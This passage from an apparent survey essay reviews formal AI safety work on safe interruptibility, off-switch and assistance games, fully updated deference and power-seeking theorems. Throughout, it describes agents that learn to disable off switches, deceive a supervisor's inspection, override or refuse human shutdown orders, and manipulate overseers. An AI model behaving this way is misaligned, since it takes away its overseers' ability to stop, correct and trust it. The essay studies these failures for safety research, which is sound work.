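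The theorems on Q-learning and Sarsa also need a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption excludes irreparable accidents and permanent shutdown. An agent that is switched off for good has no later steps in which a bias could fade, so the theorems apply more to pauses and overrides than to the shutdown discussed in the 2015 paper. They further assume bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink suitably, and a separate table entry for each state-action pair, which a neural network doesn't have.

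As it explores, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, though at a decreasing rate. This includes any action that disables the stop button.

Always interrupting an agent in some state could prevent it from exploring there, so θ, the probability that it obeys an interruption, may have to start below 1 and rise gradually. One schedule that satisfies the proof for Q-learning is θ = 1 − 1/√n, where n counts visits to the state. After 10,000 visits, the agent still ignores 1 per cent of interruptions. The designer can reduce that share by a constant factor, but the agent then explores more slowly. The ideal agent's schedule is θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which leaves it ignoring about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster.

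### Several learners at once

Agents that would each be safely interruptible alone can stop being so when they learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, while Bob, in the car behind, never does. The cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Bob's car learns to tailgate because Adam is afraid to brake when it is right behind him. Adam can still brake, but he is afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

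The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues dropped the comparison with an optimal policy. They required instead that interruptions allow unlimited exploration and that, given the current estimates, state and action, the next update does not depend on the probability of interruption. Q-learning agents meet the second condition if each can observe the actions of all the others (Theorem 2).

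Agents that see only their own actions do not meet this condition (Theorem 3). In the proof, two agents each pick 0 or 1 and earn a reward if they match. Interruptions force one agent to pick 0 and the other to pick 1. The agent that picks 0 learns that 0 rarely earns a reward, but it cannot tell whether the interruptions or the rules of the game are the cause.

The remedy is to signal after each step whether anyone interrupted an agent, and to exclude the interrupted steps from learning (Theorem 4). This works because, in the paper's model, an interruption doesn't affect what happens next, given the state and the actions. Discarding data is not safe in general. For example, if an overseer stops a robot only when it is about to fall off a ledge, and the trainer discards those episodes, then walking along the ledge never leads to a fall in the remaining data.

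El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to later work. They expected that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into.

### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two neural-network agents in a small simulated warehouse. Each agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. The direct route crosses a tile that, half the time, holds the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button off that route disables the tile. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the environment, and in its version the direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12.

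The detour earns 38 every time. The direct route earns 42 if the agent gets through and −100 if it doesn't, for an average of −29, so an agent that maximises reward will take the detour and press the button. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that doesn't press it, so their safety score counts only the episodes without an interruption, in which the direct route is better by 4.

Each agent trained for a million steps. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions as the theory predicts, but only after a small change to its code. The tile replaces the agent's move left with a move up, which leaves it where it is. If Rainbow records the action as "left", its data show that moving left often fails, so it learns to avoid the interruption as it would any other obstacle in the warehouse. If it records "up",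 the interruption doesn't affect its estimate for moving left. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on how the programmer records an overridden action.

### Any modification of an agent's actions

Leike and colleagues explained their results by the standard distinction between off-policy and on-policy algorithms. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the best policy while following a different one, whereas Sarsa and policy-gradient methods are on-policy and learn about the policy they follow. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that this distinction does not predict how an algorithm responds to interruption.

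A modified-action MDP is an ordinary MDP with an added rule, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Because the rule can depend on the whole policy, it can describe a worn motor, a ban on certain actions, or a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act, as well as a stop button.

An agent can change its surroundings to escape modifications to its actions, for example by disabling a switch or hiding from a supervisor. It can also shape its own policy so that the modification doesn't take effect, such as by looking harmless to an inspector. Langlois and Everitt worked out which training objectives give an agent a reason to do either.

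**Direct reward maximisation** looks for the policy that earns the most reward, however the agent's actions are modified. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a policy and favouring those that score well. The result is by definition the best policy for the environment that includes the modifications (Proposition 1), so the agent has a reason to use both means of escape.

**Q-learning** is designed to find estimates that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. P_A does not appear in that equation, so the solution gives the best policy for the environment without modifications (Proposition 2). Q-learning converges to that solution if the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair (Theorem 6). This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result from interruptions to arbitrary modifications of the agent's actions.

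Sarsa has two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action for its update from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. Although it is on-policy, it ends up with the same values as Q-learning (Theorem 7). Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent carried out. It accounts for modifications at future steps but not at the present one, so the agent has a reason to disable a switch but not to deceive an inspector. In some environments, its equations have no solution.

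In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and then whether to complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. They also ran the algorithms on two of the gridworlds, the off-switch test and one where the agent can drink a flask of whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random.

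| Algorithm | Policy learned under the supervisor | Reward if its first choice takes effect | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation, exploits everywhere | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, exploits there, behaves well in simulation | 3 | Yes | No |

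Under the supervisor, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy learned to behave deceptively under inspection. Q-learning never learned to avoid the supervisor's trap, which Langlois and Everitt consider arguably preferable because walking into the trap makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the people in charge. Safe interruptibility can therefore be of some use even when the reward is wrong, because it keeps the agent from learning to hide its behaviour, although it doesn't correct that behaviour.

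Virtual Sarsa's off-switch results were less consistent, with some runs fluctuating between strategies. The whisky column shows a drawback of the approach. An algorithm that ignores interruptions also ignores damage to its control over its own movements, so it drinks the whisky. To get good behaviour in both gridworlds, a designer must choose which disturbances the algorithm treats as modified actions and which it treats as part of the environment.

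### Policy-gradient methods and language models

Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly, to train language models with reinforcement learning. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong wrote that it was unclear whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues cite their paper for the stronger claim that a simple modification can sometimes make on-policy algorithms, including policy gradient, safely interruptible, but the paper proves this only for Sarsa.

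In an appendix, Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. A mechanism favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy exploited this by putting most of its probability on the worst action, and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always selected the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its probability almost evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54, so the mechanism changed its policy without raising its average. Langlois and Everitt state that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, and leave a precise account to future work.

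REINFORCE credits each action with the total reward that followed it, which partly explains how an agent can learn to avoid interruption by a stop button. In the off-switch test, the agent turns towards the button or away from it before any interruption occurs. Once it has found the detour by chance, episodes with the detour earn 38 and those without it average −29, so the update makes the detour more likely. The logging change that worked for Rainbow does not help, because the total credited to the earlier steps still includes the loss from the interruption. A2C's behaviour is consistent with this explanation. Plain policy-gradient training therefore does not prevent an agent from learning to avoid interruption, and the theorems about Q-learning do not apply to it.

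A language model trained in this way won't necessarily avoid interruption. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that methods such as PPO and REINFORCE do not, in general, produce networks that optimise reward. These methods strengthen behaviour that occurs during training. If nobody interrupts a model during training, or if it never happens to prevent an interruption, there is no successful avoidance to strengthen.

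A trainer could also change the agent's experience instead of its learning algorithm. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes switching an interrupted agent into a simulation where its task appears to continue. The agent then never experiences the loss of reward that would teach it to avoid interruption, whichever learning rule it uses. The approach has worked in preliminary tests on simple grids, where the agent could disable the big red button used to interrupt it. Using it in the real world would require a simulation good enough to stand in for the interrupted task.

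### Learning from interruptions and planning around a button

The positive theorems cover what an agent learns from past interruptions, but not an agent that knows about a button and works out how to avoid it. The agent in Theorem 8 is of the second kind, since it can calculate from the odds, without ever having been stopped, that the second state is not worth entering. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis that includes the modified-action model, notes that ignoring knowledge of how people override decisions is generally suboptimal. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any agent that uses all it knows to maximise the reward it will actually receive.

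This is the limit behind Hudson's objection to safe interruptibility. The ideal agent in Theorem 18 is a planner and still counts as safely interruptible, but only because its plans leave out the override. A language model that was trained on text about off switches, or whose instructions mention a coming shutdown, has the information a planner would use, so experiments on such models test something the theorems don't address. This also applies when researchers reuse the off-switch gridworld with language models. The agent in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* receives a description of the grid and of how its actions work, so it can plan a route before anyone has interrupted it.

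Safe interruptibility also gives a learner no reason to keep the interruption mechanism working. If the button in the gridworld lay on the shortest path to the goal, a safely interruptible agent would step on it and disable the interruption tile, because it takes the route that would be best without interruptions. For the same reason, it would not prepare for a pause. Orseau and Armstrong described an agent that people interrupt every night at 2 a.m., which should leave its work in good order beforehand, and said that this might need a completely different solution.

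Recent papers cite Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper for different purposes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accurately describes its guarantee as one that is specific to certain algorithms, holds in the limit and doesn't extend to deployed agents in general. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presents its own impossibility result as a generalisation of Orseau and Armstrong's discussion. That result is about agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards, so it belongs with Theorem 8. It doesn't contradict the Q-learning theorem, because an interrupted Q-learning agent doesn't maximise the reward it receives. Thorstad lists the 2016 paper among formal results that people have used to argue against the claim that shutdown is difficult. The paper supports that argument for certain learners, but not for agents that plan with knowledge of the button.

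Other recent work uses "interruptibility" in a different sense. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong in calling for standard mechanisms that let authorised overseers stop an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word for people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and calls for developers to build the controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. Both papers are about providing these controls, whereas Orseau and Armstrong assumed working controls and studied what an agent would learn while people used them.

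## Off-switch games: deference from uncertainty about human preferences

A safely interruptible agent doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, but it also has no reason to keep a stop button working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for such a reason. Their robot has to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. If she reaches for the off switch, the robot has evidence that its plan was bad for her.

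The off-switch game is a small assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a payoff that only the human knows. Earlier papers call assistance games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Utility indifference compensates an agent for being shut down, whereas an agent in an assistance game can learn about the payoff from the human's attempt to shut it down.

### The game and its theorem

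The robot moves first and has three options. It can bypass the switch and take an action worth U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it, for U, or switch the robot off, for 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

A rational human lets the robot proceed exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring to her therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). This quantity is never lower than U and never lower than 0, so its average can't be lower than the average of either:

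E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. By Theorem 1, deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Switching itself off would yield 0, so the robot has no reason to do it.

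The result depends on a link between the human's choice and U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be worth a fixed fraction of U, and the robot could do at least as well by choosing for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference results of 2015.

The proof of Theorem 1 is correct. A corollary shows that a robot that is certain of U will wait only if it expects the human to choose correctly. The paper swaps the two cases of one equation in this corollary, but the conclusion is still correct.

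### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring yields 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p. This drops below 2, the value of acting at once, when p exceeds 0.4. The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which the robot overrides |
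|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot overrides the human if it estimates that she is more likely to be wrong than it is. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

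Their Theorem 2 covers a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She approves an action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 5, for instance, she approves 88 per cent of actions worth 10 but only 55 per cent of actions worth 1. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

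Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of approving rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track U. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed the assumptions of a normal distribution and a particular error curve. It showed that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. The robot should override the human if the benefit it expects her to block by mistake exceeds the harm it expects her to prevent. For example, a nervous supervisor might stop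 every bad action and half of the good ones. In the ±10 example, a robot that is 60 per cent confident the action is good expects her to block 3 units of benefit and prevent 4 units of harm, so it defers. At 90 per cent confidence, it expects her to block 4.5 units of benefit and prevent 1 unit of harm, so it overrides her.

Some formulas in that paper contain errors. The main theorem multiplies the loss from bad actions by the chance that the human stops them, but its proof correctly uses the chance that she doesn't. The corollary comparing acting with deferring omits a term, and its condition for overriding could never hold as printed.

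Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a human with limited rationality who communicates her preferences to the robot. They find that uncertainty about her utility is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone. This agrees with the table, where a completely certain robot would have a threshold of zero. They also object that the robot in Wängberg's model never learns what the human prefers, although learning is central to an assistance game.

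A designer can't make a robot both deferential and useful simply by making it very unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the noise in that estimate. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but reduced its value to the customer, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A robot with no idea what the customer wants can't pick a sensible action to propose.

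### What happens after the robot has learned

A robot that keeps observing people should become more confident about what they want. In the ±10 example, a robot that is 99 per cent confident defers only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Critics at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because it is uncertain, but it has an incentive to reduce that uncertainty. Little is lost when it stops deferring if it has learned the right preferences, but it is dangerous if it has become confident in the wrong ones.

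The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with a robot that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The robot drops the first theory but can't decide between the other two. A guess would have a 50% chance of being right, so shutting down is better than guessing if people left alone would achieve more than half as much of the true goal as the robot could. But the robot could also refuse to shut down, find out which theory is correct, and then fully pursue that goal. If finding out takes little time and effort, this is better than either guessing or shutting down.

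People in the story want neither paperclips nor staples. The robot can't discover this, because it gives every other goal a probability of zero.

The robot in the original game cannot refuse and investigate, because the human's decision is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, writing that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide whether to act. A robot that expects to be better informed later also has a reason to protect itself now. The 2015 corrigibility paper contains an early form of this worry, in which a robot meant to satisfy people drugs them, and studying people more closely might only teach it which drugs work best.

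Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, replied to the blog post that the paperclip example needs a robot that starts out certain of something absurd, which should never happen. He argued that a robot with a broad prior (its probabilities before seeing any evidence) would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He saw no problem with continued observation if it is guaranteed to be harmless, and if it isn't, the robot has a reason to ask first. He also argued that a robot whose errors lose only 0.1 per cent of the achievable value would probably still do far better for people than they could on their own.

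Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answered that a robot can stop deferring while still uncertain. It stops once it expects that no further evidence will settle its remaining doubts, and it can foresee reaching that point. He expects any learning rule people can currently write to end up far from human values. He added that nobody would need to switch off a robot with a perfect rule, but the robot still wouldn't let anyone edit that rule.

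According to the blog post, the disagreement is about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. The theorem can't settle this because it compares the robot's options using the robot's own probabilities. It gives the robot a reason to defer about things it knows it is unsure of. Russell's point about small errors holds when the error in the outcome is small, but a small mistake in the rule for learning preferences could still produce a very bad outcome.

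### An error in the prior or the reward model

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a single programming error can have this effect. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely preferences the human has. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot is still unsure which preference the human has, but it prefers the risky route either way because it values that route at 2 or 54.

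A shutdown button doesn't help. The robot may learn the human's preference from her order to stop, but continuing looks better to it than stopping under either preference, so it ignores her. The error and the harmful preference occur together in 5 per cent of games, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Nobody can gain more than 2 in this game, so its expected value is negative whatever orders she gives.

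Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown order. The human can now order the safe route and shut the robot down if it takes the other one, which yields a payoff of 1 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the tenth. A faulty robot will still avoid the place where the button works if it can. But this remedy requires only one small module to be correct, whereas the off-switch theorem requires an accurate prior and reward model.

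Carey's example shows that uncertainty is a poor substitute for an off switch, because people need the switch most when the rest of the system has gone wrong. It doesn't show that uncertainty is useless, since any design can fail if its programmers make a mistake. Carey also considers a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. He argues that a system protected against only some kinds of error will still be incorrigible when it has the others.

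### Repeated questions and their cost

The original game lasts one round, so a robot that shuts down gives up only the proposed action. Suppose instead that the robot assists someone for 100 rounds and has two possible actions, one worth −1 to her and the other +1. It proposes the first, and she tells it to shut down. A robot that maximises her utility would rather stay on and ask about the second action, which could still earn her 1 in almost every remaining round.

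Letting her answer "wait" fixes this example. She can then reject one action without ending the game, and the robot can infer from a shutdown order that nothing else is worth trying. This fix works only if she can judge the robot's future plans, which is harder than judging a single step. If the robot asks about every small step instead, the questions are easier but there are many more of them.

Each question also takes some of her time. In the ±10 example, deferring to a perfect human gains 4 when the robot is 60 per cent confident but only 0.1 when it is 99 per cent confident. If answering a question takes time worth 0.2 to her, the robot that is 99 per cent confident acts without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work had shown the main results to depend on feedback using up no time or other resources.

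Some of this lost deference is welcome, since a household robot that asked before touching each cup would be useless. The failures can also be mild, as in the 100-round example, where the robot disobeys the order to shut down but doesn't take the action she rejected.

### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

Russell and his colleagues assumed that the human knows the value of the proposed action. Garber and colleagues, with Russell as a co-author, dropped this assumption but kept a rational human and a shared payoff. In their main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

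| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which type of code the assistant has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, her policy stays the same and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do, so the ideal assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

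Garber and colleagues also generalise the original theorem. If the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, there is an optimal policy in which the assistant always defers, even if the human doesn't know everything. If the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant already knows, there is an optimal policy in which it never defers. The second case is worrying for very capable systems, because they may have more sensors and process information faster than the people overseeing them.

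Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human first sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, and the assistant always asks. When she can see the full number, the assistant's best policy is to run one of the two types of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send the human a slightly larger set of messages can also reduce deference, in some games from always asking to almost never asking. But if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss.

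These results refute the claim that an assistant with the right goal will always leave the decision to a rational person. The models are built so that the assistant bypasses her only when doing so raises her expected payoff, so the results don't show it acting against her. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff in a model may leave out some of what she cares about, so the chance to intervene may be worth more to her than the model implies. They leave open how often such examples arise in practice.

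The game also assumes that the robot will carry out the action it proposed. In *The Off-Switch Problem*, a University of Amsterdam lecture, Nalisnick points out that this may be hard to enforce. If the robot showed the human one plan and carried out another, even a rational human's approval would be worthless.

### Learning from an answer and obeying it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to a standard result about the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Under Good's assumptions, getting free information before a decision never makes the expected outcome worse. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines those assumptions and then challenges the comparison.

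Good's agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly on whatever it learns. Neth argues that designers might want a different kind of agent, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and a sensible machine would allow for faults in its own reasoning. If there is any chance that the agent will update incorrectly, there is some decision in which it is better off avoiding information.

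These arguments show that a guarantee can fail, but not how often it would. An agent that nearly always updates correctly might nearly always defer.

Neth's other objection applies even to an agent that satisfies all of Good's assumptions. In his example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about its value to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. If she always answered correctly, asking first would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception. Asking is then worth

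0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 when ε is above about 1.2 per cent, so Rob books without asking. Hearing her answer would never hurt if Rob could then do as it liked. At an error rate of 2 per cent, for example, it would book the hotel whatever she answered. Deferring can leave Rob worse off because it means giving up the option of ignoring her answer.

Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably override an unreliable answer if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, and now they have to specify a good prior over those preferences instead. Russell partly answered this kind of complaint in his exchange with Yudkowsky, where he argued that writing down a correct method for finding a square root is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. The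 comparison is fair, but nobody has yet proved that a method for learning human preferences is correct, as one can for a method of finding square roots.

Neth also considers the reply that failures to defer might be very rare. He answers that a single failure could do lasting harm if the action is irreversible, and borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. He adds that people often make misleading statements about preferences, so there is little reason to assume such failures would be rare.

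### The exception in a 2026 argument

The theorem now also marks the limits of arguments that capable agents will resist control. In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark argues that when people can override an agent, it should expect to achieve less of almost any goal it regards as settled. A goal of promoting human welfare would rule out killing everyone, but might not rule out manipulating the few people who hold the override. If 1,000 overseers watch an agent that serves a billion people, and the goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, then even wiping out the overseers' welfare would reduce the total by only a millionth.

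Clark makes an exception for agents that are uncertain about their objectives. These agents prefer to defer if their uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are rational. Clark uses the off-switch result accurately here because he includes its conditions. Fully updated deference limits how long the exception lasts, since an agent that starts out uncertain can later come to regard its goal as settled.

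Clark's definition of "settled" requires an agent to be confident of its competence as well as its goal, so an agent that knew exactly what people wanted could still value oversight if it doubted its own judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add in a footnote that a robot that knew the human's utility function might lack some crucial fact that the human knows. For either reason, a robot could keep deferring after it had learned people's preferences, though Garber's results suggest that it would defer less as it came to know more than the people overseeing it.

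Other designers no longer rely on uncertainty alone. Nayebi's 2025 design for the same game ranks deference above the robot's task, and some proposals combine uncertainty with incomplete preferences.

### Training a model to play

In the papers by Hadfield-Menell, Wängberg, Garber and Neth, the robot is an ideal decision-maker whose beliefs are given. None of these papers involves training a large language model to play the game. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, has worked on narrower problems. Astral Codex Ten describes a system that learned aerobatic helicopter flight from a skilled pilot, using a model of flight with a few unknown values.

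The blog post also claimed that nobody knew how to make modern AI systems play assistance games. Russell answered that this was true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable parts. He thereby conceded most of the claim as it applies to present language models. Yudkowsky added that one can train a system to produce a certain camera image, but nobody knew how to make it care about the objects in front of the camera. An assistance game poses a similar problem, because the robot must pursue what the person wants and treat her words and actions only as evidence of it.

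Developers commonly train language models by fitting a reward to human judgements and then optimising the model against that reward. Garber and colleagues cite an argument that assistance games would be better because a single policy would both learn what the person wants and act on it, which would give it a reason to ask questions. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. A model may write that it is unsure what a user wants, but the off-switch theorem applies only if that uncertainty also governs its actions.

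## Theorems that most goals favour power and survival

The power-seeking theorems concern agents whose goals are unspecified, unlike the robot in an assistance game, whose goal depends on what a person wants. The theorems address how many goals would give an agent the same reason to resist being unplugged as Omohundro's chess robot.

Researchers had long disagreed about whether the chess robot was typical. Some expected most highly intelligent agents to seek resources and survival, while others thought this projected human instincts onto machines. To clarify the dispute, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many simple environments where an agent can end up switched off, most goals make it best to stay on and keep options open. Later papers usually cite the version published in 2021.

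### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes and treat a goal as a reward function that gives each state a number. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent in that state could do, averaged over a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from state s, and E is the average over goals. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

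Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle permanently in situation A, B or C. Each of the four outcomes has a reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Averaged over all goals, an agent that is off receives 0.5. An agent that is on can choose the best of A, B and C, which gives it 0.75 on average. Staying on therefore gives it more power, even though A, B and C each average 0.5 as well.

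The comparison depends on which goals go into the average. If the average includes only goals that reward being off, being off has the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't assume a particular distribution of goals, so they counted rearrangements.

### Counting goals by swapping rewards

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. In six of them "off" gets the 4, because the other three rewards can go to A, B and C in six ways. An agent that ends up in its highest-ranked outcome therefore switches itself off in six of the 24 cases and stays on in the other 18.

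The proof pairs each reward function under which being off is best with one under which A is best, by swapping the rewards of "off" and A. Different reward functions stay different after this swap, because swapping again recovers the originals. So at least as many reward functions favour A as favour being off.

This works from any starting point, including a reward function designed to encourage shutdown. If being off is worth 10 and everything else is worth 0, the function has four rearrangements, and three of them put the 10 on an outcome that requires staying on. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit. When they write that "most" reward functions favour something, they mean that, ties aside, at least half of every orbit does.

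The bound of one half is weak for the example above, where the true share is three quarters. B and C allow further swaps, each producing new reward functions that favour staying on. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses such swaps to raise the bound to three quarters in an environment with one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can remain. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for the player in Pac-Man.

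### Symmetry and patience

The swap works only if the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow the other, so that relabelling states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. If the copy also matches the timing of every step, and the agent has no other way into either set of states, the result holds at any discount factor (Proposition 6.9). Turner and colleagues concede that few environments meet these conditions exactly.

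Their result on shutdown instead assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, the limiting case in which γ equals 1. Such an agent doesn't care how long it takes to get somewhere, so the proof only has to compare where it could end up. Corollary 6.14 shows that, for any given state, most reward functions lead the agent not to stay there forever if it could stay in other states instead. Models often represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so the agent can avoid staying there only by never entering. The corollary also implies that a robot tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever, though it may still pass through.

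If an agent is impatient, switching off can be best in most orderings. Suppose, in the four-outcome example, that switching off takes one step, reaching A, B or C takes three, and nothing on the way earns a reward. At a discount factor of 0.5, being off is worth its full reward, while A, B and C are worth a quarter of theirs. Switching off is then best in 18 of the 24 orderings and tied for best in the other six. Once the discount factor exceeds about 0.87, switching off is again best in only six.

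Turner and colleagues proved that power varies continuously as the discount rate γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly gains power in the limit also gains it when γ is just below 1. They left for later work the matching claim about which actions agents choose. An action can lead to more power but be best for only a minority of goals. In one of their examples, an action leads to a position with three possible final outcomes, and another leads to a position with two of the three. The first position has more power, 0.75 against 0.67, but going there is best for only a third of goals, because it is a longer route to the two shared outcomes.

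The theorems prove less than the paper's title might suggest. They cover only environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and agents that follow the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They conjectured, but did not prove, that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

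### Retargetable agents

Assuming that an agent acts optimally is demanding. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which two of the outcomes on one side can each be reached by only one action out of 10 to the power of 10 billion. The best policy finds those actions at once, but no actual learner would find them, so a real agent might have more usable power on the side with fewer outcomes.

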